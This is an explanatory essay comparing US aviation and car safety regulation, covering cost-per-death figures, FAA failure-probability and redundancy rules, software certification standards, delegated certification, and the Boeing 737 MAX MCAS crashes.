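Carmakers resisted the automatic emergency braking rule. *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that an industry group had asked a court to overturn it, calling the 62-mile-per-hour requirement unrealistic. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, 2025 models couldn't consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light.

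Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that carmakers had more than five years to prepare. The 90% figure isn't good evidence that carmakers can meet the new standard, because it includes systems that meet only the much weaker pledge. Better evidence for the group's position comes from the 2024 NHTSA rule, which reports that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided both cars and pedestrian dummies, even at higher speeds than the agency's existing tests required.

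If the technology is harder than NHTSA expected, its cost estimate may be too low. The agency assumed that every vehicle would need better software but only 5% would need another sensor, and that those sensors would cost $72 million in total. If every vehicle needed another sensor, the hardware would cost about $1.4 billion a year and the whole rule about $1.7 billion. That is roughly $3 million per equivalent life, still far below the VSL.

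If delay left two model years of cars without the required systems, about 720 more people would die over those cars' lifetimes, according to a rough estimate based on NHTSA's figures. The real number should be lower, because some cars will meet the standard early and others will have systems that partly work. False alarms matter too, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. Even so, carmakers would get more than seven years to comply with the braking rule, which has a far better return than the pilot rest rule that passenger airlines had to follow two years after the FAA published it.

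### Regulatory cost per death

Three decisions can't show how the government treats airlines and cars overall. Waycaster and colleagues reviewed 3,578 federal transport regulations from 2000 to 2009. The government had estimated significant costs for 330 of them. The researchers left out fuel economy standards, which cost $47 billion and have little to do with safety. They added up the costs for each mode of transport and compared them with the number of deaths.

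| | Cost of new rules | Deaths per year | Cost per observed death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | $6.4 billion | 21 | $31 million |
| Commuter planes and air taxis | $4.8 billion | 42 | $11 million |
| General aviation | $2.8 billion | 560 | $0.5 million |
| Private cars | $63 billion | 41,000 | $0.15 million |
| Buses | $31 billion | 45 | $69 million |

The last column divides the government's ten-year cost estimates by ten times the average annual deaths from 2002 to 2009. For airlines, that is $6.4 billion divided by 210. By this measure, airline rules cost about 200 times as much per death as car rules.

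Dividing a rule's cost by the number of deaths that still occur makes effective rules look wasteful. Suppose a $1 billion rule cuts the number of deaths over ten years from 201 to 1. It costs $5 million for each death it prevents, which is good value, but $1 billion for each death that still occurs. The second figure rises as a rule prevents more deaths, so airlines, with so few passenger deaths, will almost always look overregulated by that measure.

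At a VSL of $9.1 million, the airline rules would have to prevent about 70 deaths a year to be worth their cost. Since 21 people a year were still dying, this means about 91 would have to have died each year without the rules. That is plausible. According to the FAA paper on infant seats, about 25 of every 100 million people aboard US airliners died between 1987 and 1994. At 2010 traffic levels, that rate would mean around 170 deaths a year. Some of the improvement came from earlier rules and better technology, so nobody can say whether the rules of 2000–2009 account for 70 fewer deaths a year. The car rules would need a much smaller proportional reduction to be worth their cost, about 690 deaths a year, or less than 2% of the total.

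Some of the other figures are less reliable. Waycaster and colleagues counted the full cost of a rule under every mode it affected, so the three aviation totals add up to $14 billion, although the FAA's rules cost only $7.5 billion. This distorts the bus figure most, because most of its $31 billion must come from rules on tire-pressure sensors and stability control, which mainly affect cars. The airline figure also includes rules that have little to do with accidents, such as one that allocates takeoff and landing slots at New York airports. These problems are much too small to explain a 200-fold gap between airlines and cars, but the bus figure is probably far too high.

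### What four repairs cost

Waycaster and colleagues also examined the response to two airline crashes and two car defects. For each they calculated how likely a fatal accident would have to be for the response to break even:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (VSL × deaths per accident × number of vehicles)

The probability is for one vehicle over its remaining life, and the formula assumes that the fix removes the risk entirely.

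The first crash was American Airlines flight 587, which killed 265 people in New York in 2001. The first officer moved the rudder pedals so sharply that the tail fin broke off. Many pilots had wrongly believed that a limiter on the rudder would prevent such damage. The FAA eventually ordered airlines to modify the rudder controls on 215 Airbus aircraft. Waycaster and colleagues estimated that the whole response cost about $52 million and expected a similar crash to kill 213 people. The break-even probability is $52 million ÷ ($9.1 million × 213 × 215), or about 1 in 8,000 per aircraft.

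The second was Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000, killing all 88 aboard. Mechanics hadn't lubricated a screw mechanism in the tail well enough, and its threads wore away. The FAA then required regular inspections and lubrication on several types of airliner.

The car cases were the 2000 recall of Firestone tires, after treads peeled off and Ford SUVs rolled over, and Toyota's 2009 and 2010 recalls for accelerator pedals that could stick. The table adds how many deaths each response had to prevent to cover its cost at a VSL of $9.1 million.

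| | Cost | Vehicles | Deaths to prevent | Break-even probability per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 587 | $52 million | 215 | 6 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Flight 261 | $18.5 million | 4,400 | 2 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Ford and Firestone | $1.3–1.7 billion | 1.3 million | 143–187 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 13,500 |
| Toyota | $1.12 billion | 5 million | 123 | 1 in 61,000 |

Both airline repairs look like excellent value. The flight 587 repair breaks even if it prevents 6 fatal crashes per billion flights. Fatal airline accidents from all causes occurred at a rate of about 180 per billion flights, so the repair was worthwhile if the rudder problem would have caused at least one in 30 of them. The flight 261 repair was worthwhile if the fault it addressed would have caused at least one in 1,500. Waycaster and colleagues didn't estimate how likely either fault was to recur, but each had already destroyed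 an airliner, so these thresholds seem easy to meet.

The tire recall probably broke even. NHTSA's most likely estimate was that the tires had caused 197 deaths. At $9.1 million each, that comes to $1.8 billion, slightly more than the recall cost. Waycaster and colleagues thought the benefit could be up to three times the cost, partly because worn tires would have failed more often as they aged. But they seem to have counted the 197 deaths as 197 accidents killing 1.5 people each, which would overstate the benefit by half.

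The Toyota recalls probably cost more than they were worth. The defect accounted for at most 48 deaths, and government investigators thought driver error had caused many of those. Waycaster and colleagues tripled the observed risk because the cars had most of their lives ahead of them, but even the tripled risk was slightly too low for the recalls to break even. Their margin of error extends above the break-even point, so this result is less certain than they suggest.

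Waycaster and colleagues chose these cases because they were prominent, and four cases can't represent all repairs. But they show why fixing an airliner can cost so little per passenger. The flight 587 response cost about $240,000 per aircraft, but each aircraft had some 20,000 flights left with more than 200 people on each, so the cost was about 6 cents per passenger per flight. The tire recall cost at least $1,000 per car, and each car carried one or two people at a time.

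### Why airline passengers get more protection

Cheap fixes partly explain the difference in rules, even if people have no special fear of flying. A new part on an airliner protects around 200 people on every flight for decades, while the same part on a four-seat plane protects perhaps a fiftieth as many, on fewer flights. An agency that applies one value of a statistical life (VSL) consistently will therefore accept more rules for airliners than for small planes, and more for passenger flights than for cargo flights. The cargo decision is the clearest example because the pilots, the type of risk and the regulator are the same as for passenger flights.

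Because there are few airlines, the FAA can also get 215 aircraft repaired far more easily than NHTSA can reach millions of car owners. State seat belt laws and traffic policing also cost money and save lives, but they don't appear in the federal figures. Waycaster and colleagues doubt that counting them would come close to eliminating such a large gap.

People's attitudes to risk may also help explain the difference. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. The psychologist Paul Slovic later found that people want stricter regulation of hazards they dread, which tend to be those that they can't control and that could kill many people at once.

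Starr's distinction doesn't fit airlines well, because passengers choose to fly. Their lack of control is a better explanation. Waycaster and colleagues suggest that people demand more safety when someone else is responsible for it. They point to a 2014 survey in which 88% of people were worried about riding in a fully self-driving car, although more than 60% expected such cars to reduce crashes. In general aviation, where private pilots fly themselves and their passengers often know them, spending on new rules was only $0.5 million per death, so fear of flying alone can't explain the higher spending on airlines. But small planes also carry fewer people than airliners, so this comparison can't separate the effect of control from that of the number of people on board.

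Who gets blamed may also matter. After an airline crash, the public can demand answers from the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA, whereas after most car crashes people blame a driver. Waycaster and colleagues cite a finding that official reports attributed 86% of general aviation accidents to pilot error, including some in which a faulty part had contributed. Blaming the pilot can hide a fault that a rule could fix, and the same could happen with cars.

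Crashes that kill many people at once also get far more attention. In *Transportation*, the blogger jefftk (2012) gives the rule of thumb that the more people who would die with you in an accident, the less likely that accident is. He argues that large crashes make news, and news leads to regulation. Road crashes killed about 100 people a day in 2025, more than died on flight 5342, but one or two at a time across the country. The rule of thumb also fits the economic explanation, because a crash that kills 200 people is worth more to prevent than one that kills two. Attention probably matters most when a rule's costs and benefits are close, as they were for passenger pilots.

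Economists would add that airline passengers can't judge safety well. A car buyer can look up crash-test ratings, but a passenger has no practical way to check whether mechanics lubricated a screw in the tail. If passengers can't tell a careful airline from a careless one, careful airlines can't charge more for their extra work. Waycaster and colleagues also argue that crashes damage the airline's reputation more than the aircraft designer's, whereas carmakers pay for their own recalls and compete on safety. They suggest that the market may therefore do more to make cars safe, leaving more for regulators to do in aviation.

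A Cato Institute commentary, written after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, disagrees, arguing that manufacturers have every reason to avoid crashes because everyone notices them and knows who built the plane. As evidence, it cites a rate of one fatal accident per 3 million large passenger flights in 2018. But those flights were closely regulated, so the rate can't show how safe they would have been without regulation.

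The market explanation has another weakness, because car buyers don't bear all of the risk from their cars. A buyer has little selfish reason to pay for brakes that save a pedestrian. NHTSA made this point in its braking rule, saying it couldn't assume carmakers would adopt pedestrian braking as quickly as systems that protect the people inside. It had also found that only about 70% of vehicles had stability control or rear cameras when it encouraged them through ratings but didn't require them. On this argument, rules that protect pedestrians should be among the strictest in transport.

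### Whether the difference is a misallocation

Some would argue that a government that values every life equally should spend money wherever it saves the most people, so spending 200 times as much per death on airlines as on cars wastes lives. The Cato Institute commentary goes further and argues that people's greater horror of dramatic crashes shouldn't shape policy at all.

The 200-fold figure can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show what either set of rules achieved. To save the most lives for a given cost, regulators should compare the next rule they could adopt in each mode. If the next airline rule would save a life for $9 million and the next car rule would do so for $600,000, they should adopt the car rule first, however much the government has already spent on either mode. If both rules cost less per life saved than the VSL, they should adopt both.

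The government also has no single safety budget that it can shift from planes to cars. Passengers pay for pilots' rest through their fares, and car buyers pay for better brakes. If the FAA had abandoned the pilot rest rule for passenger airlines, the $462 million would have stayed with airlines and their customers instead of paying for safer cars. The executive order that makes agencies offset the cost of new rules brings aviation and car rules closer to competing with each other, but the savings still have to come from repealing old rules.

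Individual decisions are better evidence. The FAA's choices on cargo pilots and infants show that it limits spending on airline safety, and the repairs after flights 587 and 261 were probably well worth their cost. The rest rule for passenger pilots was borderline. The clearest waste of lives in these cases is on the roads. A rule there that would save an equivalent life for well under $1 million, or about $3 million on a pessimistic estimate, may not take effect until 2031. Cutting airline safety rules would not prevent those road deaths.

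## Failure probabilities and redundancy in aircraft and car design

An airliner has more than one of almost everything that keeps it flying, including engines, hydraulic systems and flight computers. This redundancy exists partly because a federal rule limits how often dangerous failures may happen and forbids any design in which one failure could destroy the aircraft. Federal car standards contain no such general rule. They mostly require particular equipment, such as the brakes, to pass performance tests.

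The airliner rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. Its current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show compliance.

### Severity classes

The manufacturer first lists what each system does and works out what would happen if the system stopped doing it or did it wrongly. Engineers call each bad outcome a failure condition, and worse outcomes have to be rarer. Losing every airspeed display is one failure condition, whether the cause is a blocked tube, a broken wire or a software error.

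| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to fly reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

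The regulation requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen in the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. The accompanying guidance sets the numerical limit at one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will accumulate 60 million hours, so a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring.

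The FAA doesn't treat the calculated probabilities as exact. Data on component failures are rarely precise, so the agency may accept a result up to three times the limit for the two worst classes of failure. It can also reject a result below the limit if experience shows that the failure does happen.

Aircraft safety rules also forbid any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight and show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA accidentally dropped this ban from its general rule in 1970 and restored it in 2024, though manufacturers kept following it in the meantime.

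Regulators need the ban on single points of failure as well as the limit of one in a billion because nobody can test a valve for a billion hours, and the FAA considers any estimate that a single part is that reliable too uncertain to trust. A manufacturer can realistically show that a valve fails once in 100,000 hours. If the aircraft has two valves and can fly with either, the manufacturer needs evidence that each valve is that reliable and that the two won't fail together.

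One exception is a bursting engine, which can throw out fragments that no practical design could always survive, so separate rules cover it. The FAA also lets engineers disregard a failure so implausible that any experienced person would agree it won't happen, but they can't justify this with a probability calculation.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the limit when they were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s, and in the general British rules that followed. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Systems should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airliner had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions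 and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas.

The limit comes from the safety record of 1960s aircraft and two round numbers. Its derivation doesn't use the VSL or the cost of redundancy. When the Department of Transportation nearly doubled its VSL in 2008, the permitted failure rate stayed the same. The FAA's economic case for the 2024 rule was based on manufacturers' costs, not on lives saved. The FAA found that the rule would cost manufacturers little or nothing, because they already had to meet nearly identical European requirements, and that a single set of rules would save them money.

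A regulator using the value of a statistical life (VSL) would probably have chosen a strict limit too. Suppose a better design cuts the probability of one catastrophic failure condition from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per hour, on an aircraft that carries 150 people and flies 60,000 hours. Over the aircraft's life, the design prevents 0.08 deaths on average, a benefit worth about $1.15 million at today's VSL of $14.2 million. Many backup parts cost less than that. But a limit based on the VSL would vary with the number of seats and the price of the backup, whereas the actual limit is the same for a 50-seat jet as for a 500-seat one.

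The derivation also only loosely fits how safe airliners are now. US airlines fly roughly 20 million hours a year. If every aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions exactly at the limit, system faults would destroy about two airliners a year, far more than they do. The FAA says the numbers aren't accident-rate goals, and that it kept them because aircraft designed under them, along with the ban on catastrophic single failures, have been acceptably safe.

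### Fault trees and shared causes

Engineers often calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster at the top and branches down to the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of these failures when all of them must happen, and add them when any one is enough. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small.

A flight control might have two channels, either of which can fly the aircraft. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same one-hour flight is (1/100,000)², or 1 in 10 billion. This is a tenth of the limit of 1 in a billion.

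Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a fire or a faulty batch of chips. The aircraft loses control if both channels fail separately or if the shared cause strikes:

(0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² + (0.01 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷

The shared cause raises the total failure probability from about 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times the limit. The obvious improvements don't help much because the shared cause accounts for 99.9% of the risk.

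| Design | Separate failures | Shared cause | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, nothing shared | 1 in 10 billion | None | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two channels, 1% shared | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Three channels, 1% shared by all | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable, 1% shared | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
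| Two channels, 0.01% shared | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

Adding a third channel makes almost no difference, and making each channel ten times as reliable still leaves the probability of failure at ten times the limit. The designer has to reduce the failures that channels share to about one in every 10,000 failures.

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the methods for analyzing shared causes of failure to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports that when it assesses a problem with safety equipment, much of the risk often comes from the chance that the same problem affects the backups.

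The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If a shared cause such as a fire could disable both channels and bring down the aircraft, the design violates the ban on single failures, however low the probability calculated in the fault tree.

### Keeping failures independent

In July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, burst in flight. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its controls, but fragments from the engine severed the lines of all three, according to NASA's *No Left Turns*. The crew had never trained for a total loss of hydraulics, and no procedure existed for it. More than 100 people died when the crew tried to land at Sioux City. If each hydraulic system failed once in 10,000 hours, a fault tree that assumed independence would have given a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing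 all three in the same hour.

Physical separation is the main defense against an event like this. Designers run pipes and wires along different routes so a single fragment or fire can't reach them all. The FAA's guidance describes an inspection of each zone of the aircraft to see whether a fault in one system could damage its neighbors. A separate analysis covers everything that an outside threat, such as a bird strike, burst tire or lightning, could damage at once.

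Separation doesn't protect against a shared design mistake, because two identical computers at opposite ends of an aircraft will make the same error at the same moment. Manufacturers therefore sometimes use dissimilar hardware and software. The Airbus A320, for example, has two kinds of flight control computer with different processors and different programs. But separately written programs can still share mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder to handle, so different programmers get them wrong. Writing separate programs also doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification if all the programmers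 work from the same one.

Monitoring allows an aircraft to disconnect a faulty channel before it does harm. With three sensors, two can outvote one that gives a wrong reading, but a disagreement between only two doesn't show which is right. This benefit is lost if a system uses only one sensor, as the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX did. Monitors also fail, so if a fault would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA requires the probability of the fault and a failed warning occurring together to stay within the limit of one in a billion.

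Monitoring matters most for backups that nobody uses until the main system fails. Suppose one of the two channels is a backup, and mechanics check it every 1,000 flight hours. If it fails once in 100,000 hours on average, it will be broken without anyone knowing about 0.5% of the time. The chance of losing both channels is then 1 in 20 million per hour, fifty times the limit, even if no single cause can disable both. To meet the limit, the backup needs a check about every 20 hours. An airliner can fly that many hours in two days, so it makes sense for the aircraft to test the backup itself.

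The 2024 rule tightened the requirements for hidden faults, which manufacturers must eliminate where practical. If a hidden fault plus one more failure would be catastrophic, the hidden fault may be present no more than one-thousandth of the time, and the other failure must be no more likely than 1 in 100,000 per hour. The FAA attributes an earlier accident, the crash of Lauda Air flight 004 in Thailand, to one hidden failure and one active failure. A thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, deployed in flight. The agency responded by ordering a third lock, so that three failures would have to coincide for a reverser to deploy in flight.

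### What the calculations miss

A fault tree includes only the failures that analysts thought of. The NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) examined four US airline crashes that killed 715 people, about 60% of those who died in airline accidents from 1994 to 2001. In each case, investigators had questioned how the FAA approved the aircraft.

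After USAir flight 427 crashed, an FAA review found that the Boeing 737's rudder system could fail in several ways that hadn't been considered in its original certification. After the fuel tank of TWA flight 800 exploded, the NTSB worried that Boeing's fault trees relied on poor data. It concluded that such analyses shouldn't be the only evidence that a fuel tank is safe.

The worn screw mechanism that brought down Alaska Airlines flight 261 fell into a gap between the rules for structures and the rules for systems. The FAA didn't count the nut that failed as part of a "system", so nobody had to assess the safety of the whole mechanism. The 2024 guidance partly closes this gap by applying the ban on single failures to structural parts within systems.

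Pilot error is harder to include in calculations of failure probability. The rudder pedals on American Airlines flight 587 were so sensitive at high speed that a pilot could overload the tail, and no certification standard covered that sensitivity. The FAA still doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so it asks pilots and other specialists to judge whether a crew would notice a failure and respond in time.

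The NTSB nevertheless called the certification process sound. The four crashes were a sixth of the 24 fatal airline accidents in those years, close to the tenth that British regulators had assumed for system faults in the 1960s. However, the NTSB chose the four as examples and didn't count every accident of this kind. The National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process* also concluded in 1998 that malfunctioning aircraft systems contributed little to the overall accident rate. But system failures that destroy large airliners can account for most of the deaths in a given period.

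### Software

Software doesn't wear out. A program with an error fails every time the conditions that trigger the error occur, and never otherwise. Its failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise, which nobody knows for undiscovered errors. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing, which would find every error, is impossible for complex systems because they can be in too many different states.

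The FAA asks manufacturers to follow a disciplined process when developing aircraft software, and the more dangerous an error could be, the stricter the process. The usual standard is DO-178C, from RTCA, a nonprofit standards body. It sets five levels, and the software's level determines which objectives the developer must meet and document.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
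| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The objectives include writing complete requirements, tracing the code back to them and testing the code against them. At level A, someone independent must also check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives.

Testing gets more thorough as the level rises. For example, a line of code might deploy a thrust reverser only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also include a case where the reverser deploys and one where it doesn't. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result on its own, which takes three tests in this example: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true.

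Critics object that all this shows how carefully people worked, but not how often the software will fail. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, though it requires more independent checking. The limit for catastrophic failures is a hundred times stricter than the limit for hazardous ones, and there is no evidence that the extra requirements make software a hundred times as reliable. Testing can't show this either. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 computers running day and night more than 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993. Faster computers don't shorten the test, because it has to reproduce the conditions of real flight.

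Defenders of certifying software through a strict process point to decades of airline service in which coding errors have caused very few fatal crashes. This is good evidence that airliner software is safe enough in use, but weaker evidence about the software alone, because pilots and backup systems have also caught errors. The process also can't make up for a bad requirement, since code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Critics are right that a one-in-a-billion failure probability claimed for a flight computer covers only its hardware, but they haven't shown that there is a better alternative to a strict process. Software that learns its behavior from data would be even harder to certify this way.

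### Cars

Some federal car standards require redundancy. In the brake test, a car traveling at 62 miles per hour must stop within 70 meters, and within 168 meters if one of its hydraulic circuits has failed. Another standard requires two separate means, typically springs, of closing the throttle when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so that one broken spring doesn't leave the engine racing. But these rules apply only to the equipment they name. If a carmaker replaces the steering column with electronics, no federal standard limits how often the steering may fail, although NHTSA could order a recall if the system proved dangerous.

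The closest equivalent to the airliner rule is ISO 26262, an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, which was first published in 2011 and is voluntary in the United States. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often a car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's level, from A to D, with D the strictest. Minor hazards get no level. Steering that turned by itself at highway speed would be level D.

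At level D, the standard's usual target for dangerous hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours, ten times looser than the airliner limit. Designers are expected to guard against 99% of dangerous single failures, weighted by how often they occur, but the standard doesn't ban such failures completely. For software, it prescribes a development process, as DO-178C does, so the same criticism applies.

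### Stopping at the roadside

The main argument for treating cars differently from aircraft is that a car can usually stop. Rating hazards by how easily a driver can control them takes this into account. If the engine quits on a highway, the driver can coast to the shoulder, but a twin-engine airliner over the ocean may be three hours from an airport.

Being able to pull over greatly reduces a car's need for backups. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it fails during the minute a driver needs to pull over is about 1 in 6 million. The chance that it fails during a three-hour flight to an airport is about 1 in 33,000, or 180 times as high. An aircraft may therefore need three channels where a car needs only two.

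A car can stop safely only if its brakes and steering work, and even then it isn't safe if it stops in a traffic lane. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying*, a report on the Sioux City crash, an airline pilot compared losing a DC-10's hydraulics to losing the power steering in a car. Losing power steering in most cars is less serious than this suggests, because the wheel still turns the tires through a mechanical link. If fully electronic steering failed in a car with no such link, the driver would be unable to steer. Even with two steering channels, an electrical fault that disables both leaves the driver no time to pull over.

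The size of the car fleet also weakens the argument. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or roughly 110 billion hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. If every car's steering failed dangerously at ISO 26262's limit of 1 in 100 million per hour, steering would fail about 1,100 times a year. If one in ten failures killed someone, which is only a guess, 110 people would die. Meeting the airliner limit would save about 100 of them. At today's VSL, those lives are worth $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $90 for each of the 16 million or so new vehicles sold annually.

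The same tenfold improvement is worth about $1.15 million on an airliner, which is a good case for more backups. But $90 is almost four times what NHTSA expects automatic emergency braking to cost per vehicle, and could pay for a fair amount of extra electronics. The ability to stop justifies a looser limit for many car systems, but not having no limit for steering or brakes, or letting carmakers skip the analysis.

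The effect of a mandatory standard would depend on what carmakers already do. Many follow ISO 26262, partly because customers and suppliers expect it and it helps them defend themselves in court. If all carmakers already met it in full, making it compulsory would save few lives. The government can't easily tell whether they do, because a carmaker doesn't have to submit its safety analysis to NHTSA before selling a car.

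## Who certifies a design: the FAA, manufacturers and delegated checks

The FAA delegates authority to aircraft manufacturers' own employees, who approve much of the evidence that the designs are safe. Critics argue that aircraft makers therefore certify themselves in practice, much as carmakers do by law.

### The evidence behind each certificate

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will demonstrate that the design meets each one. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the manufacturer must show that the design complies and the FAA must find that it does. In practice, an engineer acting for the FAA reads the evidence, sometimes watches the tests, and signs off on it.

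For a production certificate, FAA inspectors review the factory's quality system, including how the manufacturer controls drawings, checks suppliers' parts and records its work. For an airworthiness certificate, an inspector examines the finished aircraft and its records to confirm that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

A design error affects every aircraft of the type, so the FAA has to catch it before issuing the type certificate, whereas a missing bolt may affect only one aircraft and has to be caught at the factory or in the final inspection. The Boeing 737 MAX has recently had both problems. A design error killed 346 people, and missing bolts let a panel blow out of another MAX in flight.

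Manufacturers often update an old design, which requires only an amended type certificate. The parts they change must generally meet current rules, though the FAA allows exceptions where a newer rule would be impractical. The rest of the aircraft can follow older rules. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

### Delegation

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate to qualified private individuals or companies. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces the practice back to at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor set up programs to appoint individual engineers and inspectors. In the 1950s it began delegating work to companies that made small airplanes, engines and propellers.

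The 2005 rule changed who selects the people who act for the FAA. Under the older system for individual engineers, the FAA appointed each one itself. The new program lets a company set up a unit of its own employees and choose the members. The FAA planned to review those choices until a company had shown it could choose qualified people, and expected that experienced companies might eventually choose without review. Boeing joined the program in 2009.

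The FAA insisted that the program "does not introduce any type of self-certification". Unit members legally represent the FAA and must act independently of their company, although it still pays them. The FAA can withdraw a company's authority at any time and for any reason. Of the 36 people and organizations that commented on the proposal, 14 opposed it, including unions that represent FAA staff.

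In 2018, four US manufacturers used authority delegated by the FAA to approve about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to figures quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical for its own engineers. This works only if the FAA can tell which items are critical, and it often has to learn this from the manufacturer.

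### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020). Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. To make the plane handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

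The MCAS software relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the aircraft that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed pilots would recognize it and respond within seconds. The limit for major failures was loose enough for Boeing to justify using one sensor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it would have had to add a safeguard, such as comparing the two sensors, because the rules don't allow a single failure to be catastrophic.

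Boeing had evidence against that assumption. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the failure in a 2012 simulator test and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it to the agency, and no rule required them to. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a failed sensor would set off, which would distract a crew.

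The FAA knew little about the final version of MCAS. Boeing indicated early on that the software would rarely activate, so the agency didn't review it in detail. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, letting it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers didn't. The FAA didn't analyze MCAS in detail itself until January 2019, more than two months after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

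Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. Airlines wanted to move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed it. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. The FAA later agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, wanted simulator training anyway, but Boeing persuaded it otherwise, according to sources quoted by the Los Angeles Times.

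On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, which saved the aircraft. The captain didn't mention this step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people aboard died. On March 10, 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

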